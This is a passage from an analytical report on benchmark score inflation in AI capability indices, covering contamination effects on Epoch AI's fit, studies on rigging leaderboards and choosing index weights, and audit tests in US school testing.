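If WeirdML were the model's only benchmark, 10 points of inflation would raise its estimated capability by 5 index points, against 1.9 for the same inflation on ARC-AGI. If the model has scores on both, the order reverses because the steeper benchmark, ARC-AGI, has more weight in the joint estimate. Inflation on ARC-AGI then adds 10 × 5.25 / (5.25² + 2²), or 1.7 points, and the same inflation on WeirdML adds only 0.6.

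Each additional benchmark increases the denominator, so a leak on one benchmark has fairly little effect on the score of a model with clean results on many other informative benchmarks. The effect is larger for a model that barely meets the minimum of four.

The number of benchmarks can be misleading. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in the fit, even though no question had changed. Inflation on that benchmark would then count double too. The same applies to two benchmarks with different names that use the same kind of item.

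Epoch AI also gives each model a 90% credible interval, but these intervals don't always reveal inflation. They widen when inflation varies haphazardly from one benchmark to the next, because scores scatter further from the curves and the estimated noise rises. But if a model's scores are all too high by a similar amount, they still fit the curves well, so its capability estimate rises without the interval widening.

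### When many models have inflated scores

Widespread inflation makes a benchmark look easier. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, so that models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. Leaks raise these scores to 50%, 73% and 88%. An uncontaminated benchmark with a difficulty of 140 would produce the same scores. If the models' results on other benchmarks are sound, the fit estimates the difficulty as 140 and the capability estimates don't change.

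This offsets the inflation until the benchmark is used on a model whose score is not inflated. If that model has a capability of 140, it scores 27%, but with the benchmark's difficulty set at 140, that score implies a capability of 130. The model is rated too low because its competitors' scores are inflated.

The consequences are larger when the benchmark links older models to newer ones. In the earlier example, an old model A took only an easy benchmark, a newer model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the easy one has a difficulty of 120, and the true capabilities of A, B and C are 120, 140 and 150. In the table, inflation raises a score by the amount that 10 extra points of capability would.

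| Inflated scores | B on easy | B on hard | C on hard | Estimated difficulty of hard | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 27% | 50% | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| C on hard | 88% | 27% | 73% | 150 | 140 | 160 |
| B and C on hard | 88% | 50% | 73% | 140 | 140 | 150 |
| B on hard | 88% | 50% | 50% | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| B on easy | 95% | 27% | 50% | 160 | 150 | 160 |

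Model A stays at 120 throughout. If only C has an inflated score, C gains 10 points. If B and C both have inflated scores on the hard benchmark, all the estimates are correct, because the lower difficulty cancels the inflation. If only B's score there is inflated, B's estimate doesn't change and C loses 10 points.

The bottom row matters most for long-run trends. B's inflated score on the easy benchmark makes B look more capable, so its 27% on the hard benchmark makes that benchmark look harder. C never took the easy benchmark, but it then receives 10 points too many for its uninflated 50% on the hard one. Any model that connects to A only through B would gain in the same way.

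The real index has many linking models, so one inflated score changes a benchmark's estimated difficulty much less than it does here. But a practice that spreads through a whole generation of models can shift many links at once. For instance, GSM8K helps connect Llama 2-7B with GPT-5 in Epoch AI's early data, and it is one of the benchmarks on which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had been trained for the test task. Such inflation could overstate the distance between the two generations even if GPT-5's own scores were not inflated.

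An inflated anchor has the opposite effect. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so inflation can't raise its score. If inflation made the fit place GPT-5 22 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the true distance was 20, the rescaling would shrink every other distance proportionally, and GPT-6 Astra would drop from 166 to about 163.

### What Epoch AI's own checks can detect

Ho and colleagues looked for inflation by fitting their model separately to two groups of benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the groups would be similarly difficult, and compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten others. They included one benchmark in both groups to put the two fits on the same scale, and repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

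Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about 3 points on the public index, or two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (the p-values averaged 0.22), so Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or selective reporting.

This is only mildly reassuring, because a benchmark that no developer has reported may still have leaked, and one that a developer has reported once may have had little tuning. The test can detect some inflation that differs between models, but not a boost that all of them share. The shared benchmark fixes the scale, and the fit can adjust the difficulties of all the others. If leaks raised every model's score on the reported benchmarks as much as a fixed gain in capability would, those benchmarks would look easier, and the estimated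 capabilities would hardly differ between the groups.

Ho and colleagues also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times. The median estimate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend evidently doesn't depend on one or two badly contaminated benchmarks. But if most benchmarks share some inflation, almost every random selection will contain it.

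Inflation distorts the measured rate of progress only while it is growing or shrinking. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. For inflation alone to explain this, it would have had to start growing by about 8 public index points a year. Growth in METR's time horizons also seems to have sped up in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. Inflation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the acceleration, although heavier tuning for software tasks could have affected both measures.

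### Choosing which tasks to leak

Much inflation is accidental, but a developer could also choose the tests where cheating would help most. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data for that model to rank first. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which the models are candidates and each task's dataset is a voter that ranks them by score. Training on a dataset is like bribing that voter to move one candidate up while leaving the others in the same order.

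For an ordinary mean, the answer is simple. Let *m* be the number of tasks, Δ the gap between the target model's mean score and the leader's, and *G₍₁₎, G₍₂₎, …* the largest possible gains on each task, in descending order. The developer needs the smallest *k* for which

*G₍₁₎ + G₍₂₎ + … + G₍ₖ₎ ≥ m·Δ*

A model that trails by 10 points on the average score of a 57-task benchmark needs 570 extra points across the tasks to catch up. If it can gain 40 points per task, it must do so on 15 tasks. If it scores low enough on nine tasks to gain 65 points on each, those nine are enough.

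A developer could use the weighted-average formula to choose which tasks to inflate. With unequal weights, the developer would rank them by weight times possible gain. The invented model with 50.5 points on the Artificial Analysis index could gain 9 points from a perfect score on FrontierCode and 7.5 from one on Terminal-Bench-Science. Inflating only these two of the nine evaluations would raise its index score to 67, above the November leader's 65, but two perfect scores would look very suspicious.

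Gordienko and colleagues applied their method to 22 models on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They took each model in turn as the one to promote, and the table gives the median number of tasks needed to do so. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
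|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is by far the hardest to rig because it ignores margins. Raising a score from 30% to 100% on one subject adds 70 points to the total used to calculate a mean, but the gain in win rate depends only on the number of rivals overtaken, which is just one if the model was already second on that subject. Rigging the median or pairwise majority never requires raising scores on more than half of the tasks (rounded up), since first place on that many is always enough.

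The mean did better on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU partly because BIG-Bench Hard had more even room for improvement across its tasks. A typical manipulator who picked the tasks with the largest gains needed about a fifth fewer tasks on BIG-Bench Hard, and over two fifths fewer on MMLU, than one who picked tasks of average gain.

These medians describe a typical model on each list, which isn't a serious contender for first place. Models near the top need much less leakage to get there. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could be first under the mean with at most five leaked subjects, including the leader, which needs none. Under mean win rate, only the leader met that limit. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place with five leaked tasks under the mean, and about 0.5% under mean win rate. Mean win rate still helps there, but the difference is less dramatic than the one between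 the medians of 13 and 22 tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to leak is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This hardness offers little practical protection, because they solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software, and a developer willing to leak a few more tasks than the minimum can use a fast approximation.

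### How far the rigging results carry over

The calculation deliberately favours the manipulator by assuming that training on a task raises the score there to 100%, never lowers any other score, and leaves competitors' scores unchanged. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on three copies of every question raised the average score by about 11 points, leaving it far short of 100%. If 11 points were the most that training could add on each task, the manipulator of a model that trailed by 11 points overall would have to train it on every task to catch up.

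However, the calculation ignores gains that spread to tasks outside the training data. Practice with multiple-choice questions can raise scores in all 57 MMLU subjects without any leaked questions, so a developer who wants to inflate the index may need to train on fewer of its tasks than the table suggests, or none.

Counting tasks is also a poor measure of effort for MMLU, because all its subjects come in one public dataset, and leaking 45 of them takes hardly more work than leaking 16. The count is a better measure for an index whose evaluations come from different organisations, especially if some of the items are private. For example, AutomationBench-AA, part of the Artificial Analysis index, uses 657 private tasks.

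Mean win rate limits the effect of inflation concentrated on a few tasks, but it offers much less protection against inflation shared across tasks. Suppose ten models score 70, 71, 72 and so on up to 79 on every task. If tuning adds 4.5 points to the weakest model's score on every task, that model overtakes four others and moves from tenth place to sixth under both the mean and mean win rate.

The win rate also reacts strongly to small differences in scores, which is one reason HELM Capabilities doesn't use it. It depends on which models are on the list too, and this creates another way to cheat. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested "strategic nomination", among other attacks, on data from LMArena. The attack exploits a known weakness of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank and, without ties, gives the same order as mean win rate. It moved models substantially in the rankings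 and took few resources to carry out, though the test used a smaller dataset than the full leaderboard and wasn't run on the live site. A developer who can't inflate scores on 22 of 24 tasks might get the same result by entering a few extra models.

Pairwise majority avoids this problem because the comparison between two models doesn't depend on which other models are included. But it can produce a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no model ranks first. Neither benchmark had such a cycle at the top.

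## How index weights steer what developers improve

In the rigging calculation by Gordienko and colleagues, the developer picks the tasks where leaked items would add most to the total. Honest developers also respond to an index's weights. An extra percentage point on FrontierCode adds three times as much to the Artificial Analysis index as one on GDP.pdf. A developer that cares about its rank and finds both scores equally hard to improve will therefore put more work into FrontierCode.

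Two laws describe how such responses affect a measure. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. In the wording that Singh and colleagues quote, a pattern observed in the data tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people base decisions on a social statistic, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. Neither law specifies how large the distortion will be or how an index maker should respond. Answering those questions requires a model of how people divide their effort.

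### When rewards cover only part of the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In the model, an employer (the "principal") hires someone (the "agent") who divides effort among several tasks. The effort is a burden to the agent and benefits the employer, who sees only noisy signals of it, such as test scores. The agent's pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on these signals.

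Suppose a teacher teaches basic skills, which have a test, and higher-order thinking, which has none. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus per unit of basic-skills teaching is

*bonus = B₁ − dB₂*

where *B₁* and *B₂* are the values of an extra unit of basic-skills and higher-order teaching, and *d* is how much higher-order teaching each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. If both values are 1 and *d* is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If *d* is 1, it should be zero, and the school should pay a fixed wage even though it has a perfect test of basic skills. But *d* can also be negative. If each unit of basic-skills teaching makes the rest easier and brings half a unit of higher-order teaching with it, the bonus should be 1.5.

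The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Rewarding programming scores does harm if it draws researchers away from something more valuable that no benchmark covers, but it has an added benefit if models that get better at programming also get better at reasoning.

Noise is a separate problem from distortion, because a bonus that depends partly on luck makes the agent's income risky. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by both properties. Adding more items of the same kind to a benchmark reduces the noise in its scores but does not reduce distortion.

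### Deriving the best weights

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) adapted this model to AI benchmarks in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. They wrote it for individual items, but the algebra also applies to the benchmarks in an index.

The developer chooses how much to invest in activities such as collecting data or training for longer. If *a* is the list of these investments and *y* the list of benchmark scores, then

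*y = Aa + ε*

where the matrix *A* gives the number of points that each unit of each activity adds to each benchmark. The noise *ε* has covariance *Σ* and includes the luck of a training run. The index is *vᵀy*, which means each score times its weight, added up. (The weights are *v* here because *w* will stand for what the scores are worth to society.)

The developer wants a high index score, pays a cost of ½*aᵀCa*, and dislikes risk to a degree *r*. It therefore maximises

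*vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv*

The best investment is the one at which a little more effort would add exactly as much to the index as it costs. This gives *Aᵀv = Ca*, or

*a⋆ = C⁻¹Aᵀv*

The developer's effort rises in proportion to the weights. The resulting gain in scores is *Aa⋆ = Mv*, where *M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ* measures how strongly each score responds to the weights.

The index maker anticipates this response. Haupt and colleagues assume that it acts in society's interest, so it adds up the value of the score gains and subtracts the developer's costs and risk:

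*W = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv*

At the maximum, *Mw = (M + rΣ)v*, so the best weights are

*v⋆ = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw*

As an example, take an index with a coding benchmark and a science benchmark. Suppose the coding score responds four times as strongly to its weight as the science score does, and no activity improves both, so *M* = diag(4, 1). The two scores have equal and independent noise (*Σ* is the identity matrix), *r* is 1, and a point on either benchmark is worth 1. Then

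*coding weight = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8*

*science weight = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5*

If the developer didn't mind risk, both weights would be 1. Noise reduces the science weight more because the developer bears the same risk there for a quarter of the improvement. Scaled to add up to 100%, the science weight is 38% and the other is 62%.

In this example, equal weights of about 0.71 each would do almost as well as the optimal weights, giving a *W* of 1.79 compared with 1.85. But the optimal weights make development more lopsided. Coding scores rise 6.4 times as much as science scores, compared with four times under equal weights.

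Competition can reverse this preference for whatever is easy to improve. Haupt and colleagues also analyse two equally capable developers who compete for a prize. The same formula applies, but a number that depends on the prize and can be negative replaces *r*. In the example, this number becomes negative once winning is worth about 2.5 more than losing. When the difference is about 4.1, coding gets 36% of the weight and science 64%. The prize then leads developers to put in more effort than the results are worth, so it is better to put more weight where they respond less.

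### Which items are cheapest to improve

Haupt and colleagues separately estimated the inputs to optimal weights for items in OLMES, a standard collection of tests that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. They didn't compute a set of optimal weights for a real benchmark.

They estimated the cost of improvement using EvoLM, a family of small research models. They compared versions with 4 billion parameters that differed only in the amount of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) or reinforcement learning. For each item, they fitted a straight line to the chance of a correct answer and used typical prices to convert the line's slope into dollars.

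| Cheapest way to improve the item | Share of items | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

Each cost is for raising accuracy from 0% to 100% along the fitted line, so a gain of 10 percentage points would cost a tenth as much. Haupt and colleagues conclude that counting all items equally would steer developers towards items that fine-tuning can improve cheaply, and that weights designed with incentives in mind would reduce this distortion. But their single-developer formula gives the opposite result when items are equally valuable and equally noisy, as the coding and science example shows.

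The estimates for single items are very uncertain. One HellaSwag item, about performing tricks with trained dogs, ranks as the 1,489th cheapest to improve of about 14,900, but the 95% interval for its rank runs from 194th to 13,373rd. Supervised fine-tuning appeared to be the cheapest way to improve it, at $385 for a 10% gain. Yet EvoLM's fine-tuning data consisted of mathematics problems, which are unlikely to have taught the model anything about dogs. If the gain is more than chance, the model probably learned something about answering questions in general.

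The other ingredients also affect the weights. HellaSwag scores varied about three times as much between training runs as MMLU scores did, after allowing for difficulty, which would lower HellaSwag's weight. For *w*, Haupt and colleagues used a survey of 1,500 workers about where they want AI to take over or help. Each of the 52 mathematics items in the comparison served workers' wishes less well than at least one general-knowledge item. This result depends heavily on whose wishes are counted, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out consumers, scientists and safety. The cost and noise estimates also come from models far smaller than those leading today's indices.

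### When part of the gain is inflation

The main limit of this model for judging an index is that *W* is calculated from the scores themselves, so five points from leaked answers count as much as five points from better programming. The original model didn't have this problem, because Holmstrom and Milgrom kept the employer's benefit separate from the signals. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to her geography class in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. In their model, her pupils' scores could rise without any benefit to the school.

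One can restore the distinction with a second matrix, *G*, which gives the effect of each activity on the abilities that the benchmarks are supposed to measure. The developer's choice stays the same, because the index still rewards scores. But society now values *wᵀGa⋆* and not *wᵀAa⋆*, and the best weights become

*v⋆ = (M + rΣ)⁻¹AC⁻¹Gᵀw*

If every gain is real, *G* equals *A* and this formula is the one from Haupt and colleagues. When each activity affects only one benchmark, the correction is to multiply each benchmark's weight by the share of its gain that is real. The table does this for coding and assumes all gains in science are real.

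| Real share of the coding gain | Coding weight | Science weight | Coding's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 62.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose only 25% of the gain on the coding benchmark reflects real ability, perhaps because developers mostly practise its format, and the index maker keeps the original weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Total scores then rise by 3.7 points but ability by only 1.3, while the developer's costs and risk amount to 1.85. Society is 0.55 worse off than it would be without the index. If the coding weight is cut to 0.2, society is 0.35 better off than without the index.

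If a benchmark's scores rise sharply when an index gives it more weight, the skill may be easy to teach or the test may be easy to practise for. Only the first is a reason to give the benchmark more weight. The index maker can't tell which is true from the scores alone and needs separate evidence, such as results on an audit test.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) derives the most accurate rule for scoring people who can distort their features through effort. The rule underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others so that the score is right on average. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) formalises something close to Goodhart's law, namely that manipulable data become less informative as decisions depend on them more strongly. Both results suggest that weights that predict ability accurately before developers care about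 an index may predict it badly once they do.

### Whether rankings settle in the right order

Haupt and colleagues treat every gain as valuable, whereas Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, assume that tuning for a benchmark raises the score but leaves the model's underlying quality unchanged. In their game, each developer has a model of fixed quality and decides how much to tune it. The reward depends only on the model's final rank. Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

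They prove that if an equilibrium exists, it ranks the models by quality. A better model needs less tuning to reach any given score, and they assume that this advantage doesn't shrink at higher scores. So if a weaker model were ahead and its place were worth the cost of tuning, the better model's developer could profitably take the place back. If ties go to the better model, no developer tunes at all in equilibrium.

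Often, however, there is no equilibrium. Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 79 without tuning, first place is worth 10 more than second, and B's developer could overtake A by spending 2 on tuning. B's developer will tune, and A's developer will respond by tuning too. This continues until B's developer can no longer win at a profit and stops spending. A's developer can then stop too, which gives B's developer a reason to start again. If overtaking cost 12, neither would tune and A would stay ahead. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is a ranking that never settles, rather than one that settles in the wrong order. A buyer, who sees the ranking at only one moment, may still see the wrong order.

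Chen and colleagues propose that the evaluator give every model the same tuning before the test, as in the earlier comparison of 61 models, where it harmonised rankings. Extra tuning by the developer then adds less. They estimated the effect with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on WinoGrande. With no common tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order, compared with 384,668 after 3,000 common steps. The larger figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it extends the fitted curves to more than a hundred times the range of the data. Much less common tuning may be enough, however. They estimate that about four steps would deter a developer willing to spend up to 1,000 extra steps to move up one rank.

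The result on correct order assumes that developers have similar tuning costs. If one company could tune far more cheaply than its rivals, its weaker model might take first place and keep it, because no rival would find it worthwhile to respond. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models producers who value first place on several lists, such as the best open-weight model or the best model below a certain cost. Each list adds another first place, and so another pair of neighbouring competitors for whom a little tuning may be worthwhile.

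### Competing on several abilities

Chen and colleagues give each model a single quality. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, let developers divide investment among several abilities and assume that developers care about a weighted win rate rather than rank. A win rate rises smoothly instead of jumping when one model overtakes another, so an equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough.

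Developers with similar methods can end up with similar models because the same weights reward them all. But equal weights can still lead to unbalanced models. In one of the paper's examples, an index gives two abilities equal weight, and each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in a different ability. Each developer invests only in the ability where it is more productive.

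Raman and colleagues compared the theory with LMArena ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the leader in a category, its rating there typically improved by a further 4.8 points at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Some specialities still persisted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter.

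These patterns are consistent with developers competing for the same rewards, but Raman and colleagues make no causal claim, and developers might also catch up because good methods spread. The ratings also can't show how much of the catching up is inflation. But if Chen and colleagues are right, the narrowing gaps are a concern, because overtaking a rival takes less effort when models are close together, which makes tuning for rank more tempting.

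### Influencing the choice of benchmarks

So far, the developers have taken the weights as given. Esposito and Zhang add the possibility that a firm spends effort *ℓ* on changing them. The weight of item *j* becomes

*ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λℓaⱼ*

where *ωⱼ⁰* is the original weight, *aⱼ* indicates whether the item favours the firm, and *λ* is how open the index maker is to influence. Influence pays more when *λ* is larger and when more depends on the score. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it establishes a motive but is no evidence that firms act on it. Esposito is also chief economist at micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI evaluation, and the paper's call for more investment in expert-made benchmarks would benefit that business.

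A small change to an index can widen the gap between two models. At the October launch of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and by 16 on CritPt. Dropping CritPt and giving its 10% weight to HLE-Diamond would have widened Claude's lead on the index by 0.1 × (31 − 16) = 1.5 points without a change in either model. This hypothetical case fits Esposito and Zhang's view that influence mostly works through which items an index includes. Such influence is hard to notice because readers don't see the benchmarks an index maker considered and left out.

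Evaluators may also inflate scores when they depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) examines this problem and compares these evaluators with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from bond issuers before the 2008 financial crisis. Its simulation omits the usual reporting delay, which maximises the inflation, so the results describe an extreme case.

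Developers also influence the choice of benchmarks openly, and sometimes for good reasons. When OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, it published evidence of faulty and leaked items, some of which outsiders would have struggled to find. But a developer can check how its own models do on both tests before it recommends one, so index makers should judge the evidence and make the choice themselves.

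## Score inflation in school testing

An audit test is a second test of the same construct, one that nobody has prepared for. Researchers in the United States have used audit tests on schools since about 1990. By then, states and school districts had begun to judge schools by test scores, and the scores had risen suspiciously fast. In the late 1980s a doctor, John Cannell, reported that almost every state claimed to score above the national average, which became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

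The standard design compares gains on a high-stakes test, meaning one with consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, with gains on an audit test over the same years:

*estimated inflation = ΔH / s_H − ΔA / s_A*

Here *ΔH* and *ΔA* are the changes in the average score on the high-stakes test and the audit test, and *s_H* and *s_A* are the standard deviations of pupils' scores. Suppose a state's average rises from 300 to 320 on its own test, which has a standard deviation of 50, and from 220 to 224 on an audit test, which has a standard deviation of 40. The gains are 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations, so the estimated inflation is 0.3 standard deviations. The audit test may be harder or easier than the state test, as long as the difference stays the same over time.

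### An old test given again

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), one of the first studies of this kind, examined third-graders in a large, poor urban district that the researchers had promised not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the study, until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

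The table gives the typical school's score as a grade equivalent, in which 0.1 is one month of school. A score of 3.7 is the national midpoint for pupils in the seventh month of third grade, which is when the district gave the test.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, then recovered. The official results for 1990 matched those for 1986, but pupils who took Test C in 1990 scored about four months lower than pupils had in 1986. They may still have known as much mathematics, because teachers in 1986 were preparing pupils for Test C, which presumably inflated that year's scores. Test C also had older and easier national norms. After adjusting for these, Koretz and colleagues estimated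 that the typical school's 1990 score was six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

The reading results are less clear. Scores on the old test also fell by about four months, but scores on Test B had hardly recovered since the switch. After the same adjustment, the typical school did about equally well on both tests in 1990.

The gap between Test B and Test C scores also varied greatly among schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Ranking the schools by Test B would have put some of them far too high.

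Pupils might have done worse on Test C because they had no reason to try. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different items of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. Like Test C, this form had no consequences, yet the scores were within a month of the official ones. This also makes it unlikely that teachers had taught these pupils the exact items or altered their answer sheets, because neither would help on new items. The check isn't conclusive, since practice from the official test could have made up for lower effort, and these pupils were stronger than the rest of the sample. Demographic change is also an unlikely explanation, because the share of minority pupils in the typical school changed by less than two percentage points.

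The parallel form had new items but didn't expose the inflation, probably because teachers had prepared pupils for the style and content of Test B in general. The researchers exposed it with their own test of the same content, which used open-ended questions. They used results from two other districts to allow for its harder format. Pupils scored seven months lower on this test than on Test B in mathematics, and three months lower in reading.

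### Kentucky and Texas

Most later studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, as the audit test. It typically samples about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools for each state, subject and grade. Each pupil answers only some of the items, so the test can cover much more of a subject than one pupil could get through. It gives no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains nothing by preparing pupils for it.

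Kentucky introduced a new high-stakes test in the early 1990s. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on this test but fell slightly on NAEP, and Education Week (2008) quotes Koretz calling the state gains "bogus". Koretz and Barron found in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998) that mathematics scores improved on both tests, but the gains were about four times as large on the state test. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky educators attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

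In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected how schools evaluated teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on TAAS and NAEP over four years. In fourth-grade reading, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and students of colour gained 0.15. On TAAS, the gains were between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the group. Klein and colleagues describe the TAAS gains as several times greater than the NAEP gains in every comparison.

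Such ratios can be unreliable because the NAEP gain is often small, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, a state gain of 0.35 standard deviations is seven times a NAEP gain of 0.05. If the true NAEP gain were 0.10, the ratio would halve to 3.5, but the estimated inflation, which is the difference between the two gains, would fall only from 0.30 to 0.25. The difference is therefore a better measure of inflation than the ratio.

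In Texas, the choice of test also changed comparisons between groups. The gap between white and Black pupils was large and growing slightly on NAEP, but on TAAS it was about half as large by 1998 and shrinking fast. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time preparing for TAAS. A ceiling on TAAS could also explain part of the difference, because some pupils got almost everything right and couldn't show how much more they knew. But a ceiling would hold down the TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

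Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after TAAS. The table shows the correlations between some pairs of tests, first across pupils and then across school averages.

| Pair of tests | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
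| The other mathematics test and a practical science test | 0.53 | 0.71 |

A school's average on TAAS mathematics did not help predict its average on the other mathematics test, but it predicted its TAAS reading average very well. This would be expected if schools differed mainly in how hard they prepared for TAAS, with shared inflation of their mathematics and reading scores. But 20 schools from one part of Texas are too few to establish this, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

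### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

A test samples a small part of a subject, much as a poll samples a small part of the electorate. In *A Measured Approach*, Koretz (2008) imagines an employer who estimates applicants' vocabularies by testing them on 40 words. The words are a good sample at first, but if somebody teaches them to the applicants on their way in, most will get high scores regardless of their vocabularies.

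Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Three of them (working more effectively, teaching more and working harder) normally raise real achievement, so the gains should also appear on other tests and outside school. Cheating, such as giving pupils the answers or changing their answer sheets, produces only inflation. The other three are reallocation, alignment and coaching, which can produce real gains, inflation or both.

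Reallocation means moving teaching time and other resources towards what the test covers. Whether it inflates scores depends on what gets less attention as a result. Suppose topic *i* makes up a share *dᵢ* of the subject and a share *tᵢ* of the test, and pupils' mastery of it changes by *gᵢ* points. Then

*inflation = Σ (tᵢ − dᵢ) gᵢ*

In this invented example, teachers have moved time from statistics to arithmetic and algebra.

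| Topic | Share of subject | Share of test | Change in mastery (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 25% | 40% | +10 |
| Algebra | 25% | 40% | +10 |
| Geometry | 25% | 20% | 0 |
| Statistics | 25% | 0% | −10 |

The test score rises by 8 points, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only 2.5, so 5.5 points are inflation. Nobody has cheated, and the pupils have improved at arithmetic and algebra.

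Koretz explains in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) that alignment, which means matching the test and the teaching to an official curriculum, isn't enough to prevent score inflation, although many policymakers thought it would be. He considers alignment a form of reallocation. Even if the test in the table consisted entirely of important topics from the curriculum, the result would be the same, because statistics is on the curriculum too.

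Coaching means teaching pupils to exploit small details of the test, many of which have nothing to do with the subject. A well-known example is Pythagoras' theorem, *a² + b² = c²*, which gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle. Test writers like whole-number answers, and few small triangles have them, so they usually use sides of 3, 4 and 5 or 5, 12 and 13, or multiples such as 6, 8 and 10. A pupil who has memorised these "Pythagorean triples" can see 5 and 12 and write down 13 without knowing the theorem, but can't find the answer when the shorter sides are 4 and 6 and the longest is √52, or about 7.2.

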